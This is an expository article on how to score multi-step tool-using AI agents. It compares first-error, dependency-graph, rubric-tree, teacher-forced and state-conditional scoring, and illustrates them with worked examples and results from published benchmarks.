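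The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly, but real errors often cluster. If an agent gets every call right in half its tasks and every call wrong in the other half, its first-error score is 0.50. If the same number of errors were scattered independently over ten-call tasks, the score would be 0.10.

Errors cluster somewhat in the results of *GRAFT* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The models were small language models trained to write out a sequence of tools before running any of them. The paper reports *prefix accuracy at K*, which is the share of tasks needing at least *K* tools in which the first *K* are all correct. On a set of audio, video and image tasks, the trained version of Llama-3.2-3B chose the first tool correctly in 90% of tasks and the first three in 76%. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, the second figure would be 0.9³, or 73%. With a plain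 prompt and no special training, the same model scored 44% and 15%, compared with 9% from the same calculation. An agent that gets the first tool right is probably more likely to be working on an easy task, and so to get the next ones right too.

### What happens to published results

Wang and colleagues scored the same models by all the rules above. They built *MTU-Bench* by turning existing conversations, such as flight bookings, into tool-use tasks with GPT-4, and experts checked the test set. These are the results, in per cent, for conversations with several turns that each involve a single tool. The models are now old, but the comparison between rules is still useful:

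| Model | Plain average | Softened average | First-error score | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.67 | 67.36 | 45.35 | 29.63 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 72.01 | 65.19 | 44.18 | 24.07 |
| MTU-LLaMA | 66.94 | 58.74 | 32.47 | 9.26 |
| Qwen-Max | 64.96 | 57.88 | 35.53 | 20.37 |
| Qwen2-72B | 58.52 | 50.28 | 25.15 | 14.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.51 | 40.81 | 12.70 | 1.85 |

The paper describes its first-error score as the position of the first wrong turn divided by the number of turns. But one weak model scored exactly 0, so the score must count only the turns before the first wrong one.

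GPT-4's first-error score was 28 points below its plain average, so more than a third of its plain-average credit came from correct turns after an error. For GPT-3.5, the share was three quarters. The choice of rule also affects the ranking. MTU-LLaMA, which Wang and colleagues trained themselves, was ahead of Qwen-Max by plain average but behind it by the first-error rule. In conversations that needed several tools, Qwen1.5-72B had a higher plain average than GLM-4-Plus (52.94 against 49.17) but a much lower first-error score (7.34 against 39.48).

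Wang and colleagues prefer the softened average as a compromise. They checked it against human judgments of two models on 50 conversations and found a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.93 between the human judges. They did not report the same check for the first-error score, so the study gives no direct evidence that people would also give no credit after the first error.

Gao and colleagues report the *average correct prefix length*, which is the number of correct tools before the first error, averaged over tasks. This equals the numerator of the first-error score. On the audio, video and image tasks, the trained Llama model averaged 3.09 tools and got the whole sequence right in 74.8% of tasks. The plain prompt averaged 0.89 tools and got 11.3% of sequences right. Another method, GNN4Plan, always chose a next tool that could legally follow the last one, but a legal sequence can still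 be wrong for the request, and the method averaged only 2.05 tools and got 37.65% of sequences right.

A prefix length is hard to interpret without the length of the tasks. Garg and colleagues report it alongside *prefix accuracy*, which divides it by the longer of the two sequences. Their system, PADME, uses GPT-4 to turn written procedures into a graph of steps and decisions, and then follows the graph. Its average prefix length was 2.49 steps on simulated science experiments and 2.31 on simulated household tasks, with prefix accuracies of 0.44 and 0.74. The science prefixes were slightly longer on average but covered a much smaller share of the task.

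On a set of business procedures, PADME and a simpler method that planned everything in advance were equally likely to end with the correct action (0.74). PADME had the longer correct prefix, at 5.15 steps against 3.42. But it had the lowest rate of matching the whole reference path, at 0.30, while one of the other methods reached 0.47. Garg and colleagues attribute PADME's low rate to the flexible order of steps in those procedures. If several orders are acceptable, a step that differs from the reference path may not be an error, so the prefix scores may also treat acceptable steps as errors.

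Feng and colleagues' results show how much each added requirement costs. They tested 13 models, including these five, and all the figures are percentages:

| Model | Tools in order, extra calls allowed | Tools, no extra calls before the match ends | Tools and arguments | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.71 | 44.97 | 26.11 | 65.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.73 | 48.54 | 30.81 | 51.42 |
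| Kimi-K2 | 57.57 | 42.11 | 25.90 | 50.61 |
| GPT-4o | 50.76 | 46.26 | 26.55 | 43.72 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 45.31 | 31.32 | 17.26 | 52.23 |

The first column is already a kind of first-error score. It counts how many of the experts' tools the run calls in order, starting from the first, and ignores any other calls in between. Run C would get full marks. The second column stops counting at any unexpected call, which lowers GPT-5's score by about 13 points. Requiring correct arguments as well lowers it by another 19. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the experts' path more closely than GPT-5 but gave fewer correct final answers.

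In a second version of the test, the questions described the steps to take. All 13 models scored higher on the stricter tool measure, with Qwen3-32B rising from 9.51 to 26.10. Models therefore lose some credit under this rule for not guessing the experts' method rather than for making a mistake.

### The argument for the rule

The case for withholding all later credit can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

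1. A score should give credit for progress on the task.
2. After an error, the later steps rest on a false basis.
3. A step that rests on a false basis makes no progress on the task.
4. Therefore, steps after an error should earn no credit.

Run A fits this argument well. Once the agent has the wrong customer, checking the refund policy for that customer's order doesn't help the person who asked, and paying the refund makes things worse. Credit for choosing `issue_refund` at the right point would reward the agent for part of the harm.

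The argument also applies to work in which each step transforms the output of the last. Yu and colleagues give the example of a map that must be converted to the right coordinate system before it is used to calculate an area. Feng and colleagues observe that applying an unnecessary transformation to satellite data makes correct results very difficult to obtain in later steps.

*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) uses a similar principle to label steps in written reasoning. Its instructions tell a model judge to give 0 to a step that contains an error and to any later step that continues from it. But a step that corrects the error, or takes a new and correct approach, gets 1. Applied to whole calls, this scoring would give run A 1/5, the same as the first-error rule, and run C 5/6. Under this scoring, the second premise holds only while the agent is still relying on the mistake.

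The second premise can mean two things. One is that an error makes further errors more likely. Gao and colleagues describe this in tool planning, where the model predicts the next tool from text that includes its earlier wrong choice. *TurnBench-MS* (2025) found a similar pattern in a multi-round reasoning game. Models rarely corrected themselves after a first mistake, and those that were still wrong became more likely to stay wrong with each round, until this was nearly certain after the fifth.

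That evidence doesn't show that a special rule is needed. If an error leads to more errors, the later steps will fail their own checks and the plain average will fall anyway. The first-error rule changes the score only when a later step passes, so it is justified only if the second premise means that even a passing step is worthless after an earlier error.

Whether that is true depends on the test. In *Bridging Perception and Action*, the grader gives the model the correct history before each step, whatever the model did earlier, so an early error can't contaminate later steps. Giving early steps more weight may still reflect their importance in real use, but it doesn't measure damage that occurred in the test. Wang and colleagues, whose results include many correct turns after an error, say that the plain average measures whether each use of a tool succeeds independently and leaves out the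 effects of earlier errors. The first-error rule instead assumes that an error always invalidates every later step.

A more modest case for the rule doesn't need those premises. Gao and colleagues present the correct prefix as a measure of how far a model gets before its first error. It accurately describes where runs start to go wrong, whatever the later steps are worth. The argument from those premises is needed when someone uses the score to decide which agent did better work.

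It faces three objections:

- Some later steps don't depend on the failed one, as when an agent books the wrong hotel and then correctly looks up a train time.
- An agent can do sound work on a wrong input, as in run A, where it checks that the order qualifies before paying the refund.
- An agent can repair its mistake, as in run C, and then the steps that follow no longer rest on it.

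## When later steps do not depend on the failed one

The first-error rule treats a task as a chain in which each step rests on all the steps before it, but many tasks branch. Suppose the customer who wants a refund also gives the shop her new phone number, so that the reference path has a sixth call:

6. `update_phone(customer_id, phone)` replaces the number on her record.

Call 6, which updates the customer's phone number, needs only her id from call 1. In a new example, **run D**, the agent passes the stranger's id to call 2 and refunds the stranger, as in run A. It then uses the right id in call 6, so the customer's phone number is updated correctly. If each call counts as one step, run D scores 1/6 under the first-error rule, because credit stops at call 2. It scores 2/6 under a rule that follows the dependencies, which gives credit for calls 1 and 6.

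The first-error score also depends on the order in which the agent does unrelated tasks. If the agent had updated the phone number right after call 1, and the grader accepted either order, the same six calls would have earned 2/6 under the first-error rule too.

### Withholding credit only downstream

To score by dependency, someone first writes down which calls each call needs:

| Call | Needs | What it takes from them |
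|---|---|---|
| 1. `find_customer` | – | – |
| 2. `list_orders` | 1 | customer id |
| 3. `check_policy` | 2 | order id |
| 4. `issue_refund` | 2, 3 | order id, amount |
| 5. `send_receipt` | 1, 4 | email address, refund id |
| 6. `update_phone` | 1 | customer id |

The dependencies between calls, drawn as arrows, form a *directed acyclic graph*, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its start. The grader then judges each call separately. Finally, it goes through the calls, taking each one after the calls it needs, and cancels a call's credit if any call it needs has none. In run D, call 2 fails its own check, so calls 3, 4 and 5 lose their credit. Call 6 keeps its credit because it depends on call 1, which was right.

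The dependency graph matters most when the grader accepts values taken from earlier replies. Such a grader might fail only call 2, and the plain average would then be 5/6 even though the run paid a stranger. If the grader instead compares every argument with the reference path, calls 3 to 5 also fail, and the plain average is 2/6, the same as the dependency score.

Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *INTERLOCK*, write this kind of scoring as a recursion. If *cᵢ* is 1 when item *i* passes its own check and 0 otherwise, and *Dᵢ* is the set of items it depends on, its credit is:

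*kᵢ* = *cᵢ* × (the product of *kⱼ* for every *j* in *Dᵢ*)

If each step depends on the one before it, *kᵢ* is *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *cᵢ*, and averaging the credits gives the first-error score. If no step depends on any other, averaging the credits gives the plain average of the *cᵢ*. The two rules are the extreme cases of one formula, and choosing between them is a claim about how the task's steps depend on one another.

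Hao and colleagues generate office tasks, such as closing a payroll, for training agents. Their items are criteria for the finished files rather than tool calls, but the arithmetic is the same, and a failed criterion removes credit only from the criteria that depend on it. In one of their tasks, an agent correctly calculated that an electrical panel had 53 kW to spare and then assigned 88.5 kW to it. Under the recursion, a criterion for the calculation would keep its credit even though the assignment failed.

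They also group the criteria, and failing an essential criterion reduces its whole group's score to zero. However, they use these scores only for diagnosis. A run enters the training data only if it meets every mandatory requirement, so partial credit cannot get a faulty run accepted.

Multiplying works because each check is all or nothing. With fractional scores, it could penalize one shortfall several times. Call 4 needs call 2 both directly and through call 3, so if call 2 were half right and the others fully right, call 4 would get 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. *WEAVE* (2026), a coding test built from changes to real software projects, avoids this by capping an item's credit at that of its least complete prerequisite, so call 4 would get 0.5. The paper uses "phantom credit" for the marks this removes, which a later part would otherwise earn by passing its own tests while something it needs is unfinished.

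### Rubric trees

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) arranges the dependencies as a tree. It has 130 web-research tasks whose answers can be thousands of words long, and a program checks each answer against a *rubric tree* made for that task. The leaves are simple checks that score 0 or 1, and each node above them combines the scores of its children. The trees average 50 nodes, and the largest has 603. The program grades the final answer instead of the tool calls, but the same problem arises because one part of an answer can depend on another.

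A *sequential* node puts its children in order, and if one fails, the children after it earn no credit. If a task asks for a certain paper and then for the first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper gets no credit for the email address. The first-error rule applies only within that branch, so the failure doesn't affect the scores of other branches.

A *critical* node is one whose failure reduces its parent to zero. The rest are non-critical and allow partial credit. The scoring rule, which the paper calls "gate-then-average", gives a parent:

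- 0, if any critical child scores below 1
- the average of the non-critical children, if every critical child scores 1 and there are non-critical children
- 1, if every child is critical and scores 1

A small tree for the extended refund task could look like this:

- **Whole task**
  - Right customer (critical)
  - Refund (non-critical)
    - Right order and amount paid (critical)
    - Receipt reaches the customer (non-critical)
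    - Closing message gives the amount (non-critical)
  - Phone number updated (non-critical)

If only the receipt goes astray, the refund branch scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and the whole task scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Other failures give:

| What went wrong | Refund branch | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt astray | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Receipt astray and amount missing from the message | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong amount paid | 0 | 0.5 |
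| Wrong customer | 0 | 0 |

The middle two rows show a weakness in the formula. An agent must pass the critical checks to score at all, but those checks don't count toward the average. As a result, an agent that pays the right refund but misses both extras scores the same as one that pays the wrong amount.

*CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for 420 tasks that span several websites. Twelve graduate students, given an hour per task, fully completed only 10% of the tasks they attempted and averaged 35% partial completion. According to a review of their failures, they could do the individual steps but typically missed one requirement in a long task. The agent Comet passed 67% of the checks on complex actions and 58% of those on reading visual content, yet its partial completion was 48%. Failed critical checks may explain some of that gap by wiping out credit elsewhere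 in the branch, though the trees also contain other kinds of checks.

### Softening the gate

Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, tried rubric trees on 120 PowerPoint tasks and found the gate too harsh. One task was to add a fourth virtual processor to a diagram. An agent added the circle for it, but put it in the wrong place and didn't update the timing chart. The gate gave this attempt 0. Their replacement averages the critical children and the non-critical children separately:

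parent = max(0, critical average − 0.3 × (1 − non-critical average))

If a node's children are all of one kind, the parent gets their plain average. In the refund tree, the refund branch now scores 0.85 when only the receipt step fails and 0.70 when both extras fail. Paying the wrong amount still reduces the branch to 0. But the whole task then scores 0.85, because the tree marks the refund as non-critical and non-critical failures can take off at most 0.3. Anyone who switches to this formula would need to mark the refund as critical, since the labels change meaning.

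To test their rubrics, Gandhi and colleagues had people prepare attempts at 30 tasks with a known degree of completion. The scores ranked the attempts much as the people did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.77. The rubrics put every attempt with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones in the right category, but only 44% of those with "some progress" and 62% of those with "significant progress". The scores were therefore least reliable for the middle cases that partial credit is meant to measure. These figures are for the new formula alone, so they don't show that it matches human judgment better than the original gate.

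### Counting the steps that never ran

A grader can also skip any check that depends on a failed one. In *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026), agents build complete business applications from a long written specification. The benchmark has 30 tasks, with 5,370 checks joined by 6,167 dependencies. A check runs only if its prerequisites have passed. Otherwise the grader skips it, gives it 0 and keeps its marks in the denominator. If a check needs a model judge and the judge's service is down, the grader removes that check's marks from both the numerator and the denominator.

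Suppose a task has 100 marks. The agent earns 20 and fails checks worth 20, the grader skips checks worth 50, and an outage affects the last 10. Only the marks affected by the outage are excluded from the total, so the score is 20/90, or 22%. Excluding the skipped checks as well would raise it to 20/40, or 50%, and would reward an agent for breaking its application early enough to avoid most of the test.

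Ren and colleagues describe skipping as a way to avoid penalizing one basic error repeatedly. However, a skipped check lowers the score as much as a failed one. Skipping only changes the log, which shows one failure followed by skips instead of many apparent failures.

The results suggest that skipping was common. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, scored 20.68%. In a closer look at 480 pieces of functionality from two agents, the application never ran stably in 63.5% of cases. Code for a later feature may have been sound in some of those cases, but there is no way to tell if its check never ran.

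The graders also differ in how they treat a partly complete prerequisite. *Mind2Web 2* treats any critical score below 1 as a failure. In *SaaSBench*, some checks give partial marks and any score above 0 counts as a pass, so a prerequisite that is one-fifth complete still lets every later check run and earn full marks. *WEAVE*'s cap is between the two in strictness.

### Tracing failures through a graph

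*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a dependency graph to find where a run went wrong. It divides the run into steps of five types: planning, choosing a tool, filling in its parameters, executing the call and writing up the result. GPT-4o scores each step from 1 to 5, given the output of the steps it depends on. A step fails if it scores below a threshold, which is 2.5 for parameters and 3 for the other types. If a step it depends on also failed, AgentEval labels the failure *propagated* and traces it to the lowest-scoring of those steps. Otherwise, it labels the step a *root cause*.

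They tested this on 450 cases from three business workflows: customer service, data analysis and document processing. Experts labelled all 987 steps in 150 of the cases and judged 195 of them to be failures. The comparison included a version that scored each step without the graph, using the same judge and the same scoring instructions:

| Method | Failing steps found | False positive rate | Root cause identified |
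|---|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 41% | 8% | – |
| Each step separately | 67% | 15% | 38% |
| Steps with the graph | 89% | 7% | 72% |

Human annotators agreed with each other on the root cause 81% of the time. The graph helped more in longer runs. The share of failing steps found rose 15 percentage points in runs of up to three steps and 28 points in runs of six or more.

The improvement in finding failures probably comes from what the judge reads, since the graph determines which earlier outputs appear beside each step. It can't come from the tracing, because the program traces a failure only after the judge has flagged it. A grader could get some of this improvement without withholding any credit.

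Across all 450 cases, the program counted 847 failed steps, 312 of them root causes and 535 (63%) propagated. This supports the view that errors lead to more errors, although some of the 535 may have been separate mistakes, because the program labels a failure as propagated whenever a step it depends on also failed. Guo and colleagues checked the root causes in 30 failing runs by replacing the faulty output with a correct one and scoring the later steps again. The scores improved in 26 of the runs.

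These figures cover only failed steps, but the objection to the first-error rule is about steps that succeed after an unrelated error. The workflows were also mostly sequential, so they had few independent branches where the two scoring methods could give different results.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, from training. It rewards an agent for valid progress through a task's dependency graph, on the hypothesis that an unrepaired error invalidates only the steps that depend on it. When the researchers turned the graph into a single chain, so that every later step depended on the error, the trained agents did worse. This suggests that the chain gave a poorer training signal, which is some evidence against using it for scoring as well.

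### The cost of drawing the graph, and of drawing it wrong

Dependency scoring requires someone to decide which steps depend on which, while a first-error score needs only a reference path. *Mind2Web 2* took at least 1,000 hours of human work, including writing the tasks. Gandhi and colleagues spent about 150 hours on their 120 rubrics, even though language models wrote the first drafts. Guo and colleagues estimate that setting up a new workflow takes 20 to 30 hours, or 12 to 18 if it resembles an earlier one.

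A mistake in the graph can make the score wrong even if every verdict is right. An unnecessary arrow, for example, can deny the agent credit it earned. Suppose that in run B, after mistyping the email address in call 5, the agent updates the phone number correctly in call 6. It should score 5/6, but it scores 4/6 if the author drew an arrow from call 5 to call 6 just because call 6 comes later.

A missing arrow gives the agent credit it didn't earn. The shop might require an identity check before anyone changes a phone number, and the tool for that check might reply only "yes" or "no". A graph like *TRAJECT-Bench*'s, which connects tools only by the values they pass on, would have no arrow from the check to the change. An agent that failed the check and changed the number anyway would therefore keep its credit for the change.

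Language models can draw the graph more cheaply. In *CAP*, a model decides which checks are critical. *ASCon* (2026), which looks for the source of failures in teams of agents, has a model list the dependencies between steps. The model is told to count a step as dependent on an earlier one if it uses that step's output, works within a goal or constraint that step set, or responds to it. These criteria may suit a search for causes, but they are very broad for scoring. If the opening step sets the goal, nearly every later step depends on it, so an error there would cancel the credit for almost the whole run. A step that corrects a mistake would also lose credit, because it responds to the mistake and so depends on it.

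*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) estimates the strength of each dependency from a model's internal activity, so it doesn't need a list of dependencies. It treats an early step as more likely to be wrong when later steps that depend strongly on it also look wrong. The method produces weights, so a grader would still have to decide how much credit to deduct from a step that depends only weakly on a failed one.

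Even a carefully drawn graph can leave out the step where the error happened. Suppose the agent in run D had also used the stranger's id in call 6. It would have changed the stranger's phone number, but a grader that accepts values from earlier replies might pass the call. Call 6 doesn't depend on call 2, so the graph wouldn't cancel it, and the score would still be 2/6. The agent's mistake was choosing the wrong person from the reply, and the graph has no item for that choice. Adding one, with calls 2 and 6 depending on it, would cancel everything after call 1 and lower the score to 1/6, the same as under the first-error rule.

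## Sound steps taken from a wrong value

Dependency scoring doesn't change the score for run A, in which the agent refunds a stranger. Calls 3 to 5 all depend on the wrong id in call 2, so they lose their credit, as they do under the first-error rule. The second objection is that the agent made only one mistake, so a score that treats four calls as bad understates how well it does this kind of work.

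### Three standards for a later call

Whether calls 3 to 5 are correct depends on what the grader compares them with:

- **Path agreement.** A call is correct if its tool and arguments match the reference path.
- **Supplied history.** Before each call, the grader replaces the agent's earlier calls and their replies with the correct ones. A call is correct if it is the right next step from there.
- **Sound continuation.** The agent keeps its own history, mistakes included. A call is correct if it is the right next step from the value the agent now holds.

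With three checks on each call, run A's plain average is 11/15 by path agreement. By sound continuation it is 14/15, because the agent loses only the mark for the arguments of call 2. The grader can't apply the supplied-history standard to the record of run A, because calls 3 to 5 respond to a stranger's orders. The grader would have to test the agent again, correcting its history along the way. If the agent made only the same error at call 2, it would also score 14/15, but the corrected history would keep that error from affecting later calls.

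*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines "step accuracy" as whether a step follows correctly from the model's previous value, even if that value is wrong. The models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. If the total should be 40 but the model has 38, and the next number is 5, then 43 counts as a correct step.

### Supplied history against the agent's own

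Researchers often call the supplied-history method *teacher forcing* and a test in which the agent keeps its own history *free-running*. Teacher forcing is useful for testing one component at a time. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a program that gives a model a short list of likely tools at each step, based on past successful runs. With the right history supplied, GPT-5.4 chose the correct tool 61.9% of the time when the list had five tools, and 57.2% of the time when it saw all 128.

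That gain did not appear in free-running tests, where GPT-5.4 completed 58.3% of tasks with the program and 58.2% without it, even with a longer list. One early miss could put the agent in a sequence that the past runs did not contain, leaving the program with few relevant examples. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did improve, by up to 15.2 points. Task completion and tool choice are different measures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the history, but it shows that a gain in one test may not appear in the other.

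*When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap in customer-support conversations. When four small models were given the correct history at each turn, extra training raised their average success rate from 28.5% to 47.7% of turns. When the models worked from their own history, the best one completed only 8 of the 77 workflows that needed tools. A model judge that also checked for policy violations and missing information passed none of the workflows.

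Errors carried forward are only part of the explanation. Most of the improvement was in written replies. Even with the right history, the best model's tool calls matched the reference only 18.1% of the time, and the workflows averaged about two tool calls each, so a model that weak would rarely complete one under any protocol. Laskar and colleagues acknowledge that the free-running test may have rejected valid alternatives because it required exact reference calls and used fixed customer messages.

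Supplied history can also make an agent look better than it is. *CONFETTI* warns that a model may pick up the style of the reference calls or learn from them which call follows which, and so do better in later turns than it would without them.

### A test with hidden functions

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, ran both kinds of test on the same tasks and later rescored the free-running results by sound continuation. Each task is a chain of one, two, four, six or eight calls, and this number is the task's *depth*. Every tool takes a whole number *x* and returns

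(*a* × *x* + *b*) mod *M*

which is the remainder when *a* × *x* + *b* is divided by *M*. Each tool has its own *a* and *b*, and the agent never sees them. The number it holds determines which tool it should call next: one tool if the number is even, another if it is odd. It then copies the number into the call.

In a small example of this kind, tool F returns (7*x* + 3) mod 1000 and tool G returns (5*x* + 1) mod 1000. The agent should use F for even numbers and G for odd ones, and it starts with 12:

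| Step | Reference path | Agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F(12) returns 87 | G(12) returns 61 |
| 2 | G(87) returns 436 | G(61) returns 306 |
| 3 | F(436) returns 55 | F(306) returns 145 |

The agent breaks the rule once, at step 1. After that it correctly uses G for 61 and F for 306. It scores 0/3 by path agreement and 2/3 by sound continuation.

Noorain and colleagues define three quantities for step *t*:

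- *pₜ* is the probability that the step is correct when the agent has the right history.
- *gₜ* is the probability that the step is correct when the agent has its own history.
- *Lₜ* = 1 − *gₜ*/*pₜ* is the share of the agent's ability that it loses to its own earlier mistakes.

If an agent gets 60% of steps right when given the correct history and 30% when working from its own history, its accuracy falls by half, a loss of 0.5. Both tests allow the same number of retries per step, so retries don't explain the difference.

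These are the results for the two models with the most data. Each figure covers all the steps in tasks of that depth, not just the last step:

| Model | Depth | Right history (*p*) | Own history (*g*) | Loss (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |
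| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 |
| Allam-2-7B | 1 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.000 |
| Allam-2-7B | 2 | 0.383 | 0.350 | 0.087 |
| Allam-2-7B | 4 | 0.427 | 0.208 | 0.514 |
| Allam-2-7B | 6 | 0.475 | 0.150 | 0.684 |

At depth 1 there is no earlier history, so the two tests are identical and the loss must be zero. By depth 6, both models lose more than two thirds of their ability. For Llama-3.1-8B, the loss levels off between depths 6 and 8, although the paper describes it as rising steadily with depth. Only 23 tasks had eight calls, so the figure for depth 8 is uncertain.

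### Why no later step could match

The loss looks like a measure of how badly a mistake disrupts an agent. Noorain and colleagues tried to estimate that disruption directly, as a *severity*:

severity = 1 − (accuracy after an error / accuracy before any error)

A severity of 0 means that earlier errors make no difference, and a severity of 1 means that the agent gets nothing right after an error. Another aim was to estimate how often agents recover. However, none of the 869 steps that came after an error in the free-running runs matched the reference path, so the measured severity was exactly 1.

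The example with F and G shows why. To match the reference at step 2, the agent has to pass 87 to G. But 87 is what F returns for 12, and the agent never made that call. It can't calculate 87 either, because it hasn't been given F's formula (multiply by 7 and add 3). Whatever it does with 61, the grader will mark step 2 as wrong. Step 2 then returns another number that isn't on the reference path, and the same thing happens at step 3. Going back to call F(12) wouldn't help, because that call would be a mismatch at step 2.

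An agent could return to the path only by chance, with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 at each step. 580 of the 869 steps were followed by another, so the expected number of returns was 0.0058, and the observed number was zero. An agent that often tries to correct itself would produce the same zeros as one that never tries.

This also removes any independent meaning from *gₜ*. If no step after an error can match, step *t* can be correct only if every earlier step was correct too. It follows that:

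*gₜ* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₜ*

*Lₜ* = 1 − (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₜ*₋₁)

If an agent gets 70% of steps right when given the right history, its loss at step 4 is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, however well it copes with its mistakes. The products in the first line are also the expected values of the terms in the first-error score, so a grader who averages exact matches over these runs gets a first-error score without having chosen that rule. Llama-3.1-8B's 0.179 at depth 6 is its first-error score on six-call tasks.

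Noorain and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which severity and recovery could vary. It estimated a severity of 0.92 for one agent and 0.73 for the other, though the measured value was exactly 1 for both. The standard checks on the fitting procedure found no problem because they test whether the calculation has converged, which it can do even when the data are insufficient to determine the answer.

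They argue that the same flaw affects exact matching against a fixed path in general, but acknowledge that it may depend on the hidden constants. Ordinary tasks often let the agent recover from an error. In run A, the reply to call 1 contains the right customer's id, so the agent could still have used it in a later call. The user may also give new information in later turns, and correct turns after an error were common in *MTU-Bench*. How much later credit exact matching removes therefore depends on how much of the reference path the agent can still reach.

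### The same problem in dialogue tracking

Dialogue system researchers encountered this problem earlier. In *dialogue state tracking*, a program keeps a list of everything a user has asked for, such as a hotel's name and area and the length of stay. The usual score, *joint goal accuracy*, counts a turn as correct only if the whole list is right. A detail missed in the second turn stays missing, so later turns fail even if the program records everything new. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) examined 642 conversations that ended with a wrong list and found that the first error usually came near the beginning.

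Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, give an example with six turns. The program misses two details of a hotel in the third turn, and only the first two turns have a fully correct list. By joint goal accuracy it scores 2/6, but it handled the new information correctly in four turns. Their alternative has the same form as the softened average in *MTU-Bench*, but with an adjustable λ, which is 1 in *MTU-Bench*:

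credit = 1 − *e*^(−λ × turns since the last new error)

If λ is 0, an inherited error removes all credit. As λ grows, the score approaches the share of turns that are correct in themselves. The example scores 46% with λ at 0.5.

The choice of standard changed which program scored higher. Over 7,368 turns, TripPy had slightly more fully correct lists than SOM-DST (3,926 against 3,912) but fewer turns that were correct on their own (5,875 against 6,084). People's satisfaction with 100 conversations correlated only weakly with either score, at 0.33 for joint goal accuracy and 0.37 for the softened version, which is little evidence for preferring one to the other.

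### Scoring the continuation

Noorain and colleagues' remedy is *conditional-on-state scoring*, which applies the sound-continuation standard to each call. They had saved every response, so they could rescore the existing runs without querying the models again. Steps before any error scored the same under both methods because until then the agent's value matches the reference value.

For steps after an error, severity fell from 1 to 0.149 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.316 for Allam-2-7B. At a severity of 0.15, an agent that is right 60% of the time before an error is right 51% of the time after one. Most of the apparent damage therefore came from scoring the agents against values they could not know. Some real damage remained, although the intervals were wide, at 0.02 to 0.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.07 to 0.50 for Allam-2-7B. Part of the remaining severity may reflect task length, because steps after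 an error come mostly from longer tasks, where both models were less accurate even with the right history.

Sinha and colleagues tested more directly whether past errors cause new ones. They inserted wrong answers into a model's history at different rates and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in larger models. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) separates a model's handling of each new item from the counter it carries forward. Inserting extra blocks of text harmed the counter far more than the handling of items, so a model can carry a wrong value while still doing most individual steps well.

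The severity figures come from a narrow test of six open-weight models on a free hosting service. One model completed no tasks. Three of the other five made few or no errors, so their low losses mainly show that the tasks were too easy for them. Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 steps, so its severity can't be measured. Llama-3.3-70B showed almost no loss at depth 4, but six of its seven errors there came at the last step and could not affect later steps. Its loss at depth 6 was 0.19, measured on only 12 tasks.

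The severity figures come from two models that were also poor at the basic task. Llama-3.1-8B followed the odd-or-even rule only weakly, and Allam-2-7B tended to do the opposite. Neither ever miscopied a number before its first error, so the test provides little evidence about agents that must work out their arguments. Noorain and colleagues built a version with harder arguments but didn't run it.

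One drawback of conditional scoring is that the grader needs to know the right next call from any value the agent might reach. An odd-or-even rule makes that easy, but the refund task's reference path covers only one customer. To score run A conditionally, the grader would need to know which of the wrong customer's orders was the latest and whether it qualified for a refund.

Agents also become harder to compare, because after an error they may face different tasks. One agent might pick a stranger whose order qualifies for a refund, while another picks a stranger with no orders and has to decide what to do next. A high score also no longer means that the agent completed the task. Run A's 14/15 equals run B's plain average, although run A paid the wrong person.

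The score also depends on what the agent is taken to "hold". Run A scores 14/15 only if this means the last id and the replies that followed from it. The agent also had the customer's town and a first reply listing two people. If the grader counts these too, the right next step after call 2 was to notice the mistake and go back, and none of calls 3 to 5 was sound. The definition hardly matters in the number tasks, where the rule uses only the latest number. In ordinary work, it determines whether an agent gets credit for competently continuing a mistake it could have discovered.

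### When the reference path is not the only good one

Scoring against a fixed path can also mark an error where the agent made none, because many tasks have more than one good solution. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which a circle covers half the area of a square poster 3.4 feet on a side, and the agent has to find the circle's radius. The reference path uses four calls to find the area of the square, divide by 2, divide by π and take the square root. An agent that divides by π first and then by 2 gets the same answer, 1.3564 feet, but scores only 1/4 under the first-error rule because its second call doesn't match.

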